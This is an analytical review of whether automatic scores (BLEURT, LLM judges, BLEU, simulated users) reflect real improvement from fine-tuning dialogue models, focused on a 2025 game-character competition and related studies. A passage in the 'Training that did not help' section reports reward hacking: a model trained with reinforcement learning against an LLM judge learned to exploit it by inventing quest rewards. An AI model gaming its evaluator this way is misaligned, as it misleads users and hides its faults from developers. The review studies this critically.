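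The organisers had already replaced their metrics once. In the previous edition, which began in 2023, they first used word F1 and BLEU, then compared these scores with human ratings. *Updates to Task 1 Metrics*, dipam's post on the competition forum, announced that neither metric had accurately reflected the systems' performance and that an LLM judge would become the main metric. One entrant replied that their team was building a more varied set of conversations, which they expected to produce sensible replies that were further from the references. A count of shared words would have penalised such replies.

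For Task 2 in 2025, the organisers kept an LLM judge, rescaling its scores from 1–5 to 0–1, and added BLEURT. According to AIcrowd, they were concerned that a single metric would correlate less with human judgement as teams repeatedly improved their models. A combined score is harder to exploit when the two metrics have different weaknesses. For example, a dramatic flourish may impress an LLM judge but usually takes the reply further from a plain reference.

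Task 1 has much less of this protection. It also combines two metrics, but both compare the model's output with answers from the dataset's makers, so a model that learns their habits can gain on both. The organisers say they confirmed that BLEURT correlates with human evaluation, using results from the warm-up and Round 1. Their notice gives no figures, and they did the check before Round 2, which decided the prizes. Even a high correlation across teams would not show that BLEURT measures one model's improvement correctly, as the ComperDial results illustrate.

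### The winning team's gains on Task 1

Wang and colleagues won Tasks 1 and 3 in the GPU track and came second in Task 2. In Round 1, they improved the function-calling stage of their system in three steps. The adapter in the third row averages the weights from three checkpoints, each saved after a pass through the training data.

| Version of the system (Round 1) | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
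| Qwen3-14B with the organisers' starter code | 0.457 | 0.595 |
| With the earlier turns of the conversation added | 0.478 | 0.595 |
| With a LoRA adapter for function calls | 0.536 | 0.588 |
| With weapon information added to the adapter's input | 0.682 | 0.588 |

The Task 1 score is an average, so a change in one half moves it by only half as much:

change in Task 1 score = (change in function-call score + change in BLEURT) ÷ 2.

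The team appears to have tuned only the function-calling stage and left the replies to the original model. It reports only the average of the function-call score and BLEURT, which rose by 0.058 with the adapter. If BLEURT stayed the same, the function-call score rose by 0.116. The true rise may have been smaller, because a correct call also gives the character the facts that the reference reply mentions, which can raise BLEURT too.

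Adding weapon information raised the score by 0.146, two and a half times as much as the adapter had. The model now saw the names, types and descriptions of about 20 weapons in the shop. This can help a player who describes a bow without knowing its name. It also gives the model the exact spelling that the reference call uses, which matters to the player only if the tool requires it. Wang and colleagues do not report a score for the untuned model with the same information, so readers can't tell how much of the final 0.682 depends on training.

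Further training did not always raise the score. The model scored 0.518 on Task 1 after one pass through the training data, 0.522 after two and 0.508 after three. Averaging the three checkpoints gave 0.536. Most of the gain thus came from a single pass through 40 conversations. Such quick improvement suggests that the model was learning a format and some conventions, but it may also have needed only a little training to apply a skill it already had.

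Another comparison from Round 1 is better evidence of improved skill. Llama-xLAM-2-8b, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Salesforce fine-tuned for tool use, scored 0.463 on Task 1, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.329. Salesforce did not train its model for this competition, so probably little of the 0.134 gain came from matching the organisers' particular habits. However, Wang and colleagues found that the Salesforce model did much worse on Task 2, so its better function calling did not predict how well it would talk.

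### The reported correlation with the training data

In Round 1, Wang and colleagues also trained one adapter to write all the character's replies, whether or not a function had returned information. It did worse than the untuned model. They say their testing showed that the automatic result for Task 1 had a "high correlation with the training data" and that the correlation for Task 2 was lower. They give no coefficient and do not say which quantities they compared.

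The remark could mean that models closer to the training answers scored higher on Task 1, or that results on the training data predicted results on the hidden test. The first reading fits better with the team's approach in Round 2, when they trained separate adapters for the two kinds of reply. They used only the organisers' data for replies that followed a function call, and turned to synthetic data for the others. Under either reading, the remark is a competitor's observation about a score, not a measurement of how similar the training and test data were.

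The team made the synthetic data by keeping the players' lines from the Task 2 training set and having commercial models write new replies. It trained an adapter on each model's replies, then averaged the adapters' weights.

| Training data for replies without function calls | Task 2 score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' original replies | 0.587 |
| Replies by GPT-4.1 | 0.607 |
| Replies by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.608 |
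| Replies by Qwen-Max | 0.611 |
| Average of the synthetic-data adapters | 0.615 |

Training on the organisers' own replies gave the lowest score, but it should have given the highest if likeness to the references decided the result. The LLM judge may account for this. If BLEURT did not change, the rise from 0.587 to 0.615 means the judge's rescaled score rose by 0.056, or about 0.22 points on its original 1-to-5 scale. The commercial models may have written better replies, or the judge, itself a language model, may have favoured prose by other language models. The team does not give separate figures for the judge and BLEURT, which would help to test this explanation.

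The gain from fine-tuning is unknown because the team gives no untuned Task 2 score for Round 2. The untuned model's 0.595 comes from Round 1, while the 0.587 comes from the synthetic-data experiments in Round 2, so comparing them does not show that the original data did harm. Nuriyev's system allows a rough comparison. It used the original Qwen3-14B, with special prompting, for replies that needed no function, and it scored 0.613 on Task 2's public leaderboard. The team's fine-tuned system scored only 0.002 higher, though the two systems differ in other ways.

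### Possible reasons for the difference between the tasks

Wang and colleagues do not explain why the training data was a better guide to Task 1 than to Task 2. The competition's design suggests several possible reasons, but no team tested them directly.

One likely reason is that the same tools and argument names recur across conversations, so 40 conversations can cover many of the function-call patterns in the test. Half of the Task 1 score depends on matching these patterns. In Task 2, the corresponding half comes from an LLM judge, which can give a high score to a good reply that is very different from the reference.

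The replies may also be more predictable in Task 1. When a player asks for a price and the tool returns 50 gold, almost any good reply has to include that number. When a player in Task 2 asks whether the merchant has heard tales of a legendary sword, the merchant could describe a rumour, admit ignorance or ask why the player wants it. A model can learn the writers' tone from the training conversations, but not which of these replies they will choose.

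Task 2 may also have left less room for improvement. With the starter prompts, untuned GPT-4o-mini already scored just under 0.60, and the highest Task 2 score among the published winners was 0.626. If untuned models already produce dialogue about as good as these metrics can detect, training can't raise the scores much.

All of these explanations are compatible with real improvement on Task 1, since players benefit when a model learns when to use the shop's tools. The difference between the tasks shows where training on this data raised scores, but not how much of the increase came from useful learning rather than matching the data's conventions.

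### Keeping new data close to the old

Nuriyev, who came second in Task 3's GPU track, had GPT-o4-mini-high write variations on the training conversations, which increased the data by nearly 300%. The mildest variations only reworded the dialogue. Others renamed the tools, so that check_price became lookup_pricing, and the most extreme changed the setting, such as by turning a medieval merchant into an armour supplier at a secret base on Mars. In every variation, the function calls stayed at the same points in the conversation.

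One competitor considered generating new conversations, which he thought might make his model more robust. He decided against it because he wanted to stay faithful to the original data and feared that moving too far from it would lower his score on the hidden evaluation. This is direct evidence that the metric influenced what he taught the model. His choice was reasonable for someone trying to win, but a game studio might have chosen differently, since real players won't follow the order of events in 40 written conversations.

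The added data raised Qwen3-14B's Task 1 score by about 0.03 to 0.04, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B's from about 0.5 to over 0.6. Part of this gain is probably real, because new tool names and settings make it harder for a model to rely on familiar words, as function masking did in Lin and colleagues' work. But the fixed structure would also have reinforced the makers' habits about when to call a function and how many calls to make.

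Nuriyev also found that the adapter he had trained to write replies from tool results tended to be too brief, which could make the characters less interesting. He encouraged longer replies by inserting prewritten reasoning before the model's answer. The adapter may have learned this brevity from the reference replies, which Buakhaw and colleagues describe as direct.

His system's Task 1 score fell from 0.664 on the public leaderboard to 0.632 in the final evaluation. The score of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned system fell from 0.655 to 0.640. Buakhaw and colleagues' API entry, which involved no training, also fell, from 0.586 to 0.563, so the fall probably has causes that don't depend on training. The full test set may have been harder than the part that teams could see. Teams also chose their best systems partly by the public score, and the best of many noisy results tends to include some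 luck.

Task 2 scores did not fall as Task 1 scores did. The Task 3 score is the average of the other two, so Nuriyev's final scores of 0.626 on Task 3 and 0.632 on Task 1 imply 0.620 on Task 2, slightly above his public score of 0.613. The same calculation gives small rises for the other two teams. This is consistent with Task 1 scores depending more on which calls are in the test, although the public and final figures may come from different submissions.

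### Training that did not help

More synthetic data did not always raise scores. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write role-playing conversations without function calls, removed those that were too similar, and combined the rest with the official data to get about 30,000 conversations. Supervised fine-tuning on this set raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 0.07 but lowered that of Qwen3-14B by 0.03. The researchers do not say which task these scores are for, though the content of the data suggests Task 2. They suspect that the conversations were still too uniform and that the model memorised them. The newer model may also have had less to learn from GPT-4o's dialogue.

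Buakhaw and colleagues had a much worse result with Qwen3-8B. The untuned model scored 0.449 on Task 1 and 0.587 on Task 2. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored 0.290 and 0.359. They do not explain the drop, and their larger Qwen3-14B did well after different training. Still, the drop shows that a model trained on the organisers' conversations can lose far more than it gains from learning their conventions.

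The same team tried to copy the style of the references more directly. One version retrieved similar conversations from a collection to guide the model's replies, and it scored 0.502 on Task 1 and 0.532 on Task 2. Another version rewrote each draft to match the tone and length of similar reference replies, and it scored 0.522 and 0.549. The rewriting may have added about 0.02, but the versions could differ in other ways. Both did worse than the plain Qwen3-8B on Task 2, so imitating the references did not make up for whatever the rest of the system had lost.

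Huang and colleagues then replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the models for matching function calls on Task 1 and for gaining an LLM judge's approval on Task 2. On Task 1, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.57 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.53 to 0.59. On Task 2, both models' scores fell by 0.01, even though the judge usually preferred the trained Qwen3-8B to the original.

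Their example of a player asking about quest rewards shows what the judge favored. The original Qwen3-8B gave roughly the same answer as the reference, which was that the guild pays in gold and that any rare items adventurers find on their travels do not come from the guild. After training, the clerk hinted at unique weapons and magic items from the guild. A player who believed this would choose quests hoping for rewards that the guild does not give.

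The judge's instructions partly explain the failure, because they contain no separate criterion for whether statements about the game are true. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the judge. The competition's score fell after the change, perhaps partly because the organisers combined BLEURT with a different judge. However, it fell by only 0.01, which would hardly alert a developer to a character that invents rewards.

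### Gains from prompts alone

Teams in the API track could not change GPT-4o-mini's weights, so their gains show how much a score can rise without training. Buakhaw and colleagues raised their Task 1 score from 0.422 to 0.586. Their main method was to prompt the model to speak naturally and briefly, without exaggerated role-play or guessing. They called it "Deflanderization", after Ned Flanders, a character in *The Simpsons* who became a caricature of himself. They also removed the description of the game world and added two turns of sample dialogue.

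It isn't clear which change produced most of the gain. The team's other published prompts, including several with the Deflanderization instructions, scored between 0.383 and 0.441 on Task 1, so the jump to 0.586 must have come from a particular combination of changes or some other difference in the final system. In the training conversations, the final system also matched more function names and arguments exactly, so better function calls probably account for part of the rise.

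In *Talk Less, Call Right*, Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025) found that, in a sample of 13 turns, GPT-4o-mini missed a needed call in six and clearly started talking in character before using a tool in five. They told the model to call a function first, make no more than one call per turn and use the exact argument names. Their Task 1 score rose from 0.442 to 0.531.

| Team and model | Change to the system | Task 1 | Task 2 |
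|---|---|---|---|
| Buakhaw and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Prompts | 0.422 to 0.586 | 0.598 to 0.615 |
| Ruangtanusak and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Prompts | 0.442 to 0.531 | 0.597 to 0.611 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Prompts, shorter inputs and corrected calls | 0.38 to 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Huang and colleagues, same system | Reinforcement learning | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.60 to 0.59 |

The starting scores differ because the teams used different models and starting prompts, and perhaps competed in different rounds, so scores can be compared only within a row or between Huang and colleagues' two rows. For their Qwen3-14B, the changes that didn't involve training added 0.15 to the Task 1 score, and training added 0.06. A developer who attributed the final system's whole gain over the starter version to training would have credited it with more than three times what it added.

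Prompting can also make a model match the references more closely without helping the player. In an example from Ruangtanusak and colleagues, a player asks for more information about the Hunter's Bow and how strong it is. Before the new rules, the character made two calls, one for basic information and one for the attack value, and told the player that the attack was 8. Afterwards, it made only the first call and described the bow's power as well suited to quick hunts. The team presents this as an improvement because it removes a redundant call. The change may well raise the function-call score, but the player no longer gets the attack value when asking about the bow's strength.

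In their other example, a player asks to join the Commercial Escort quest. The original system accepted the request without calling a function. The new one looked up the quest's basic information, then told the player the request was confirmed. According to Wang and colleagues, the game's functions include a separate action for selecting a quest, which the new system did not use. As with the original system, the player may therefore have received a confirmation without joining the quest.

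Ruangtanusak and colleagues also scored their best system's calls on the training conversations. It got 30.8% of function names and 23.1% of arguments exactly right. The figures rose to 71.4% and 64.3% when they gave credit for at least one matching function or argument. They conclude that much of the improvement on Task 1 came from partly correct calls. The exact-match figures correspond to 4 and 3 out of 13, so the sample may have been very small.

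The final results show the same difference between the tasks. On Task 1, the top three GPU teams scored between 0.632 and 0.640, and the top three API teams between 0.563 and 0.575. On Task 2, the GPU winners scored between 0.597 and 0.619, and the API winners between 0.621 and 0.626. The GPU teams, which were free to fine-tune, scored higher only where function calls counted towards the score. Fine-tuning is only one possible explanation, because the tracks also differed in their models and limits on input length, and the organisers may have used different test conversations for each.

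### Automatic scores and human ranks

The organisers selected the top eight teams by automatic score for human evaluation in Tasks 2 and 3. Evaluators compared each pair of teams on sample dialogues of 7 to 10 turns and recorded a win, loss or tie. Three evaluators judged response quality, including fluency, naturalness and fit with the persona. Two judged knowledge consistency, including whether responses were accurate about items and quests and avoided invented facts. The sum of the two ranks decided the result. AIcrowd's *Winners & Call for Paper* lists the top three teams in each track for Task 2.

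| Track and team | Automatic score | Response rank | Knowledge rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU: budai | 0.618 | 1 | 2 |
| GPU: opdainlp (Wang and colleagues) | 0.619 | 4 | 1 |
| GPU: test_team | 0.597 | 3 | 5 |
| API: MSRA_SC (Huang and colleagues) | 0.626 | 2 | 1 |
| API: Lee-lab | 0.621 | 5 | 2 |
| API: TU_Character_lab (Buakhaw and colleagues) | 0.623 | 1 | 7 |

Buakhaw and colleagues' system had the best replies in its track but ranked seventh of eight for knowledge. Its automatic score of 0.623 fell between those of the teams ranked first and second for knowledge. A developer could not have learned from this score alone that evaluators liked how the character spoke but often found what it said less reliable.

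The team's prompt may explain the contrast. They had told the model to be natural and brief, which suits the criteria for response quality, but they had also removed the description of the game world, and the evaluators checked consistency with that kind of information. This is a guess, because the human evaluation did not test the prompt's parts separately and the final submission may have used a different version. If it is right, the automatic score did not reveal the problem, since the team's Task 2 score rose from 0.598 to 0.615 with the new prompt.

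Wang and colleagues' system had the opposite result, ranking first for knowledge but fourth for response quality. test_team's system had an automatic score 0.022 lower, yet its replies ranked one place higher. This 0.022 gap is almost as large as the 0.028 that Wang and colleagues gained on Task 2 by replacing the original training replies with synthetic ones. A gain of that size is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the replies.

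These rows are too few to estimate how well the automatic score agrees with people. They cover only the three winners in each track, and AIcrowd chose those winners by the same human ranks that the score would need to predict. The three API teams' scores are also within 0.005 of each other. Systems that similar would be hard to order with any metric, even one that could easily separate a good system from a poor one. Ranks also don't show margins, so first and fourth place could differ by a few dialogues or by many.

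The human ranks may themselves be unstable. Nuriyev asked on the forum why the dialogue ranks in Task 3 did not match those in Task 2. The organisers replied that they had compared the top eight teams on each leaderboard separately. In the API track, Huang and colleagues' team came first in Task 2 but fourth in the dialogue part of Task 3. Different opponents, different submissions or the small number of evaluators could each have contributed to the change in rank.

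In the GPU track, human evaluators ranked the same team first for the dialogue part of Task 3. Neither the team nor AIcrowd says whether the submitted model was the one Huang and colleagues trained with the LLM judge, so the result does not show that people also favored the dramatic replies that the judge scored highly. The team came third overall because it ranked fifth on Task 1's automatic score. Wang and colleagues ranked third with the evaluators but first on Task 1, and won Task 3's first prize of $3,000. Agreement with the reference calls and replies therefore helped decide even a prize that involved human evaluation.

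The lack of human evaluation on Task 1 matters because fine-tuning raised scores most on this task, where Wang and colleagues also noticed the strongest link with the training data. Evaluators could have checked whether players received the right price, bought the weapon they wanted or joined the quest they had chosen. The published results don't show how much of the rise from 0.478 to 0.536, or from 0.53 to 0.59, a player would have noticed.

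## Fine-tuning gains checked by human judges and live conversations

A gain in an automatic score is more convincing if the tuned model also beats the original on a second measure, such as human ratings or the number of tasks it completes for users. The second measure has to differ enough from the first that a closer match to the dataset can't raise both scores.

### Player ratings without an untuned model

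ChatNPC is a game companion that responds to what players say and the mood it detects in their words. In *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions*, Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models for it on 10,000 examples and tested them on 512 from the same collection. The ROUGE-L score rose from 0.453 to 0.687 for Llama 2 70B and from 0.468 to 0.715 for Llama 3 70B. The untuned models had example replies in their prompts, so they had some chance to pick up the expected style.

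Language models drafted the replies for both training and testing. People then reviewed all 512 test replies, editing them where necessary, but only 2,000 of the 10,000 training replies. The tuned models therefore learned mostly from unedited machine drafts, and may share phrasing with the test references, which began as similar drafts. The references also left a lot of room for style, since a typical one had 41 words in reply to a five-word line from the player.

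Eighteen people then tried ChatNPC and answered four questions about its emotional responses, coherence, human-likeness and personal relevance. Of their 72 answers, 70 were "very well" or "quite well" and two were "normal". But nobody tried ChatNPC with an untuned model. Participants might have liked that version just as much, since it would have had the same memory and mood detection. Adjeisah and colleagues call the survey a pilot and do not treat it as proof of a better experience.

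The participants may not have been independent either. Eighteen evaluators had reviewed the draft replies, and the paper refers to the same section for the backgrounds of both the evaluators and the participants. If they were the same people, they rated a model that had learned partly from replies they had edited to their own taste. Human readers did notice that the model kept using the word "predicament", a fault that an average ROUGE score would hardly reveal.

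### Models that learn to imitate people

Human evaluation confirmed the gain in a study of a system meant to imitate people. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play civilians in tense encounters with the police, so that officers could practise calming them down. They transcribed 1,500 real encounters from online videos, kept 150 for testing and used the rest for training and validation. The tuned models beat the originals on four measures of similarity to the real civilian's words, on an LLM judge's realism score and in human evaluation. A tuned 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that was given only examples in its prompt.

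Matching the training data is much closer to matching real behaviour here than in a weapon shop. A general assistant tends to be polite, whereas real civilians hesitate, lose their temper and refuse to cooperate. A model that learns these habits from the transcripts gives officers more realistic practice. The transcripts also come from real encounters, so the model learns the habits of the people it has to play rather than those of a few hired writers.

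The test still used fixed conversations, so at each turn the model received the real officer's next line regardless of what it had just said as the civilian. An officer might therefore try to calm a civilian who had already apologised. The scores also measure how realistic the civilian is, which is only indirect evidence that officers will learn more.

*DialogueForge* (2025) fine-tuned three small models to imitate people talking to chatbots, then tested each on a different collection of conversations from the one it was trained on. Fine-tuning still made the simulated dialogue more human-like, so the benefit did not depend entirely on one dataset's conventions. The results varied with the training collection, which the paper tentatively attributes to lower-quality conversations in one of them.

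### Correct replies and copied facts

Similarity to the data is a less reliable guide when a system is supposed to answer questions. FaithDial is a dataset of conversations in which the system must reply using only the facts in a short passage it is given. Its makers also trained a classifier, called the Critic, to flag replies that the passage does not support. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) suspected that models trained on FaithDial were rephrasing the passage and ignoring the conversation.

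In the first test, GODEL-base, a fine-tuned dialogue model, received input with the conversation removed. Its BLEU score fell only from 15.5 to 13.1, and its Critic result improved slightly, with the share of flagged replies falling from 0.3% to zero.

The team then edited FaithDial examples to make a new test, CHARP, in which part of the passage was irrelevant. In the harder half, a model needed the earlier conversation to work out which part was relevant. In one example, the user has mentioned a sister who bakes in France and asks which other country might suit her. The passage gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, so the right reply suggests Germany. A fine-tuned model, FLAN-base, repeated both figures without suggesting either country.

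Human annotators judged several models' replies. The results below are for the harder half. "Prompted" models had no FaithDial training but saw three examples in their prompts.

| Model | BLEU | Flagged by the Critic | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 1.9% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 8.0 | 54.0% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 17.2 | 3.7% | 27% |
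| ChatGPT, prompted | 20.2 | 22.8% | 56% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 20.6 | 16.3% | 64% |

The automatic metrics ranked the small FLAN-base above Mixtral, although people judged Mixtral's replies correct more than six times as often. Mixtral and ChatGPT often rephrased the right facts, and the Critic apparently flagged the new wording as invented content. It also flagged 16% of CHARP's reference replies.

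Fine-tuning did help Llama-2-7B, doubling its share of correct replies from 13% to 27%. The metrics also showed an improvement, but they greatly overstated its size. Flagged replies fell from 54.0% to 3.7%, which would suggest that the problem is nearly solved.

Which model does better depends on which faults count. Another 37% of the prompted model's replies addressed the user's question but added information from outside the passage. This breaks FaithDial's rules, but a user might welcome the extra information if it is true. If these replies counted as acceptable, the prompted model would lead by 50% to 27%. The tuned model never added outside information, but 35% of its replies repeated the whole passage, including the irrelevant part. If replies of that kind counted too, the two models would be almost level, at 59% for the prompted model and 62% for the tuned one. Fine-tuning thus replaced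 one fault with another, and the automatic metrics penalised only the added information.

CHARP is designed to expose this behavior, so error rates on ordinary questions may be lower. The models are also old, and the strong results of Mixtral and ChatGPT suggest that more capable models need less help to use a conversation's history.

Automatic metrics can also underrate fine-tuned models. *A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics* (2024) compared seven versions of a travel chatbot. Human evaluators preferred a version trained to answer from retrieved documents, although it scored worst on Ragas, a set of automatic metrics for such systems.

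### A medical model that gained on BLEU but not with GPT-4

*When Metrics Disagree* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a medical study, reported an even larger relative gain but found no improvement on its second measure, ratings by GPT-4. The team trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B on 5,000 patient-doctor exchanges that ChatGPT had written from a database of diseases. They compared the original and tuned models on 84 exchanges, after removing cases with incomplete output. GPT-4 then rated replies to 20 queries without being told which model wrote them.

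| Measure | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.0033 | 0.0216 |
| ROUGE-1 (0 to 1) | 0.182 | 0.221 |
| GPT-4: accuracy (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4: comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-4: helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4: relevance (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The BLEU score rose by 0.018, which was a 549% increase because it started so close to zero. Most of the tuned model's wording still differed from the references. ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, rose by 22%. Both increases were statistically significant, so the tuned model had moved closer to the references.

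GPT-4 rated the original model slightly higher on all four criteria, but none of the differences was significant. With only 20 queries, these results are weak evidence that fine-tuning failed. If the accuracy comparison used a standard t-test, the reported p-value of 0.69 implies that the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.6, so the comparison could have missed a useful improvement.

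GPT-4's preferences could have affected the result in either direction. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 preferred the original model's general fluency. But the tuned model was trained on text from ChatGPT, which is made by the same company as GPT-4, so any preference for familiar writing should have helped it. GPT-4 is also not a doctor, and the team concludes that medical experts need to check such models. Both versions scored below 3 out of 5 for accuracy, which is itself a good reason not to offer either to patients.

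### Several scores from one evaluator

Additional automatic scores may apply the same standard as the first. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on three sets of conversations. Untuned Pythia models only continue text, so they may respond to a question with more text of the same kind instead of an answer. The researchers used two trained evaluators, UniEval and Themis, and GPT-4 to score held-out conversations from the same three sets.

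Nearly all scores rose, many steeply. GPT-4's rating for the largest model rose from 1.82 to 7.25 for taking turns properly and from 1.75 to 7.56 for recognising what the user wanted. UniEval's scores soon levelled off as model size increased. After fine-tuning, a model with 410 million weights scored 0.67 for naturalness, and one about 17 times larger scored 0.72. Groundedness, which measures how well a reply uses any background text supplied with the question, was the only UniEval score in the comparison that fell.

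It is unclear whether these scores measure different skills. GPT-4's four ratings correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.99 and Themis's four at 0.83 to 0.93, but the correlations between the two evaluators were only moderate. The skills may all have improved together, or each evaluator may have based all four ratings on one overall assessment. GPT-4 could have done this especially easily because it gave all its ratings in a single response. Four higher scores from one evaluator may therefore provide little more evidence of improvement than one higher score.

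Simple properties of the text explain part of the gain. On one dataset, the 410-million-parameter model's vocabulary became more varied, as the ratio of distinct words to total length rose from 0.27 to 0.76, close to the references' 0.82. The share of its wording that repeated the user's message also moved to nearly match the references'. Across the examples, these two properties accounted for about half of the variation in GPT-4's turn-taking scores.

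Some of this is clearly better behaviour, since a chatbot should answer and not repeat itself. But the models' average score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly, so they had probably learned how to converse without becoming more knowledgeable. Chen and colleagues read a few of the best- and worst-scoring examples for each metric and found the scores broadly reasonable, although some incoherent replies scored highly on UniEval. They did not have people compare the models before and after training.

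In *TalkFa*, Jamshidi, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) found a similar levelling of scores in Farsi. They trained LoRA adapters for six models on conversations that GPT-4o drafted from Wikipedia and that native speakers then corrected. Before training, the models' BLEU-4 scores ranged from 0.229 to 0.578. Afterwards, all six scored between 0.572 and 0.617, and a model with 1 billion weights scored almost the same as one with 24 billion. It seems unlikely that the two converse equally well. The scores may mostly show that every model had learned the data's rigid format of six short turns.

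Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics substantially overestimate dialogue quality compared with human judgement and GPT-4.1. The measured gain from fine-tuning may still be correct, because a metric that overestimates both versions of a model by the same amount gives the right difference between them.

### When an LLM judge is a weak second standard

An LLM judge's preferences matter most when fine-tuning changes the qualities it favours. Adjeisah and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to favour long and enthusiastic replies, and they instructed their judge not to reward either quality for its own sake. If a shopkeeper model is fine-tuned on short, plain references, a judge that favours long replies may rate it below the original model even if players get the same facts more quickly. If another language model wrote the training data, the same preference may favour the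 tuned model. In the 2025 competition, a model learned to raise its judge's scores by inventing quest rewards.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 30 models as judges of dialogue. They judged coherence and relevance better than how specific or varied replies were. None reliably handled all the kinds of changes the researchers made to replies to mislead them. Newer judges are probably better, but weaknesses in judging specificity and variety are important because a fine-tuned model may well become less specific or less varied.

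A narrower task makes a judge more reliable. On CHARP, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's answers agreed closely with those of the human annotators, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge had the conversation, the passage and a correct reply, and assigned each answer to one of seven defined categories. In the medical study, GPT-4 had the much vaguer task of rating qualities such as helpfulness. Giving a judge the correct answer is safest when there is only one, as in CHARP, because a single reference can mislead it in open conversation.

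### Conversations with a simulated user

Most of these checks rate replies to prewritten conversations. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) distinguishes such static tests from interactive ones, in which the model's reply affects what the user says next. For a booking agent, an interactive test can also check whether the user got the booking.

*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a static test goes wrong. A user wants an Indian restaurant, and the system asks which part of town they prefer. In the original conversation, the system had asked about the price, so the scripted user replies, "Expensive would be great." The system's question was sensible, but the rest of the conversation no longer fits it.

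The researchers replaced the script with a simulated user, a small language model that tracked which goals remained. They tested three systems already trained on MultiWOZ, the set of conversations about Cambridge, and measured how often each met the user's goals.

| System | Success with scripted users | Success with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
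| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

All three systems scored higher with the simulated user than on the static test, and UBAR overtook MTTOD. MTTOD's 2.6-point lead on the static test was too small to predict which system would serve an interactive user better. Scores probably rose partly because the conversations made more sense. But the simulated user was also trained on MultiWOZ, so its requests may have closely resembled the systems' training data. Cheng and colleagues tested no untuned models, so the total gain from fine-tuning is unknown.

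Further training that rewarded MTTOD for meeting users' goals raised its success rate from 91.0% to 97.1%. However, the team trained the simulated user at the same time and used it in the final test, so some of the rise may reflect a user that had adapted to the system. The team's automatic score for the coherence of replies also fell, from 97.1 to 93.8. When asked for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the trained system began its answer with "Cote is cb21uf", which left the user to guess that this was the postcode of a restaurant called Cote. A measure of completed tasks can therefore miss a decline in the quality of the conversation, much as BLEURT can miss a wrong price.

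The team's separate fluency score also got worse, but this is less informative. The score came from a language model tuned on MultiWOZ, which gave common phrases better scores and human-written replies the worst.

Newer tests usually prompt a general language model to play the user. *clem:todd* (2025) gives the simulated user one of 117 MultiWOZ goals that end in a booking and checks whether the system completes the task. Using a general model avoids training the simulated user on the same conversations as the system, although the goals still come from MultiWOZ.

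A simulated user can also cause failures by departing from its goal. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) therefore divides each goal into parts, such as requirements and preferences, and checks whether the simulated user stuck to them. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), even the best simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations for only 46.2% of task descriptions, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier simulator. The paper also reports that using an LLM judge to encourage natural behaviour did not reliably make simulated users more realistic.

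If a simulated user forgets its goals equally often with the original and tuned models, both scores fall, but the comparison between them may still be valid. A simulated user that resembles the users in the training data is a more serious problem because it favours the tuned model. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who keep their goals but are deliberately difficult. It also cites earlier work in which agents did significantly worse after researchers trained the simulated users to behave more realistically.

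*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people if they have varied profiles. But as with BLEURT's rankings, evaluating assistants well in general does not show that simulated users can reliably compare one model before and after fine-tuning.

### Why some gains held up

| Study | Model before the training | Second standard | Result for the trained model |
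|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Small general models | Human evaluation | Better |
| Chen and colleagues | Models that only continue text | Several automatic evaluators | Much better, but the skills are hard to separate |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat model with three examples | Human annotators | Better by a strict standard, worse if added information is acceptable |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat model | GPT-4, on 20 queries | No clear difference |
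| Cheng and colleagues | MTTOD, already tuned on MultiWOZ | Automatic coherence score | Slightly worse, despite more completed tasks |
| Adjeisah and colleagues | Llama models with example replies | Player survey of the finished system only | Unknown |

The starting model seems to matter. Pythia could barely hold a conversation before fine-tuning, so it had a lot of room for real improvement, and almost any judge would notice the change. Llama-2-7B was already a chat model that could answer medical questions, though not very well, when Sun and colleagues trained it. Training on 5,000 synthetic exchanges may have changed its wording more than its medical knowledge.

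Gains in similarity held up best where users, such as police trainers, wanted a model that talked like the people in the data. On CHARP, users needed the model to choose the relevant fact, but the training data had mainly taught it to stay within the passage. Human judges found that it improved at staying within the passage but made new errors in choosing the relevant fact.

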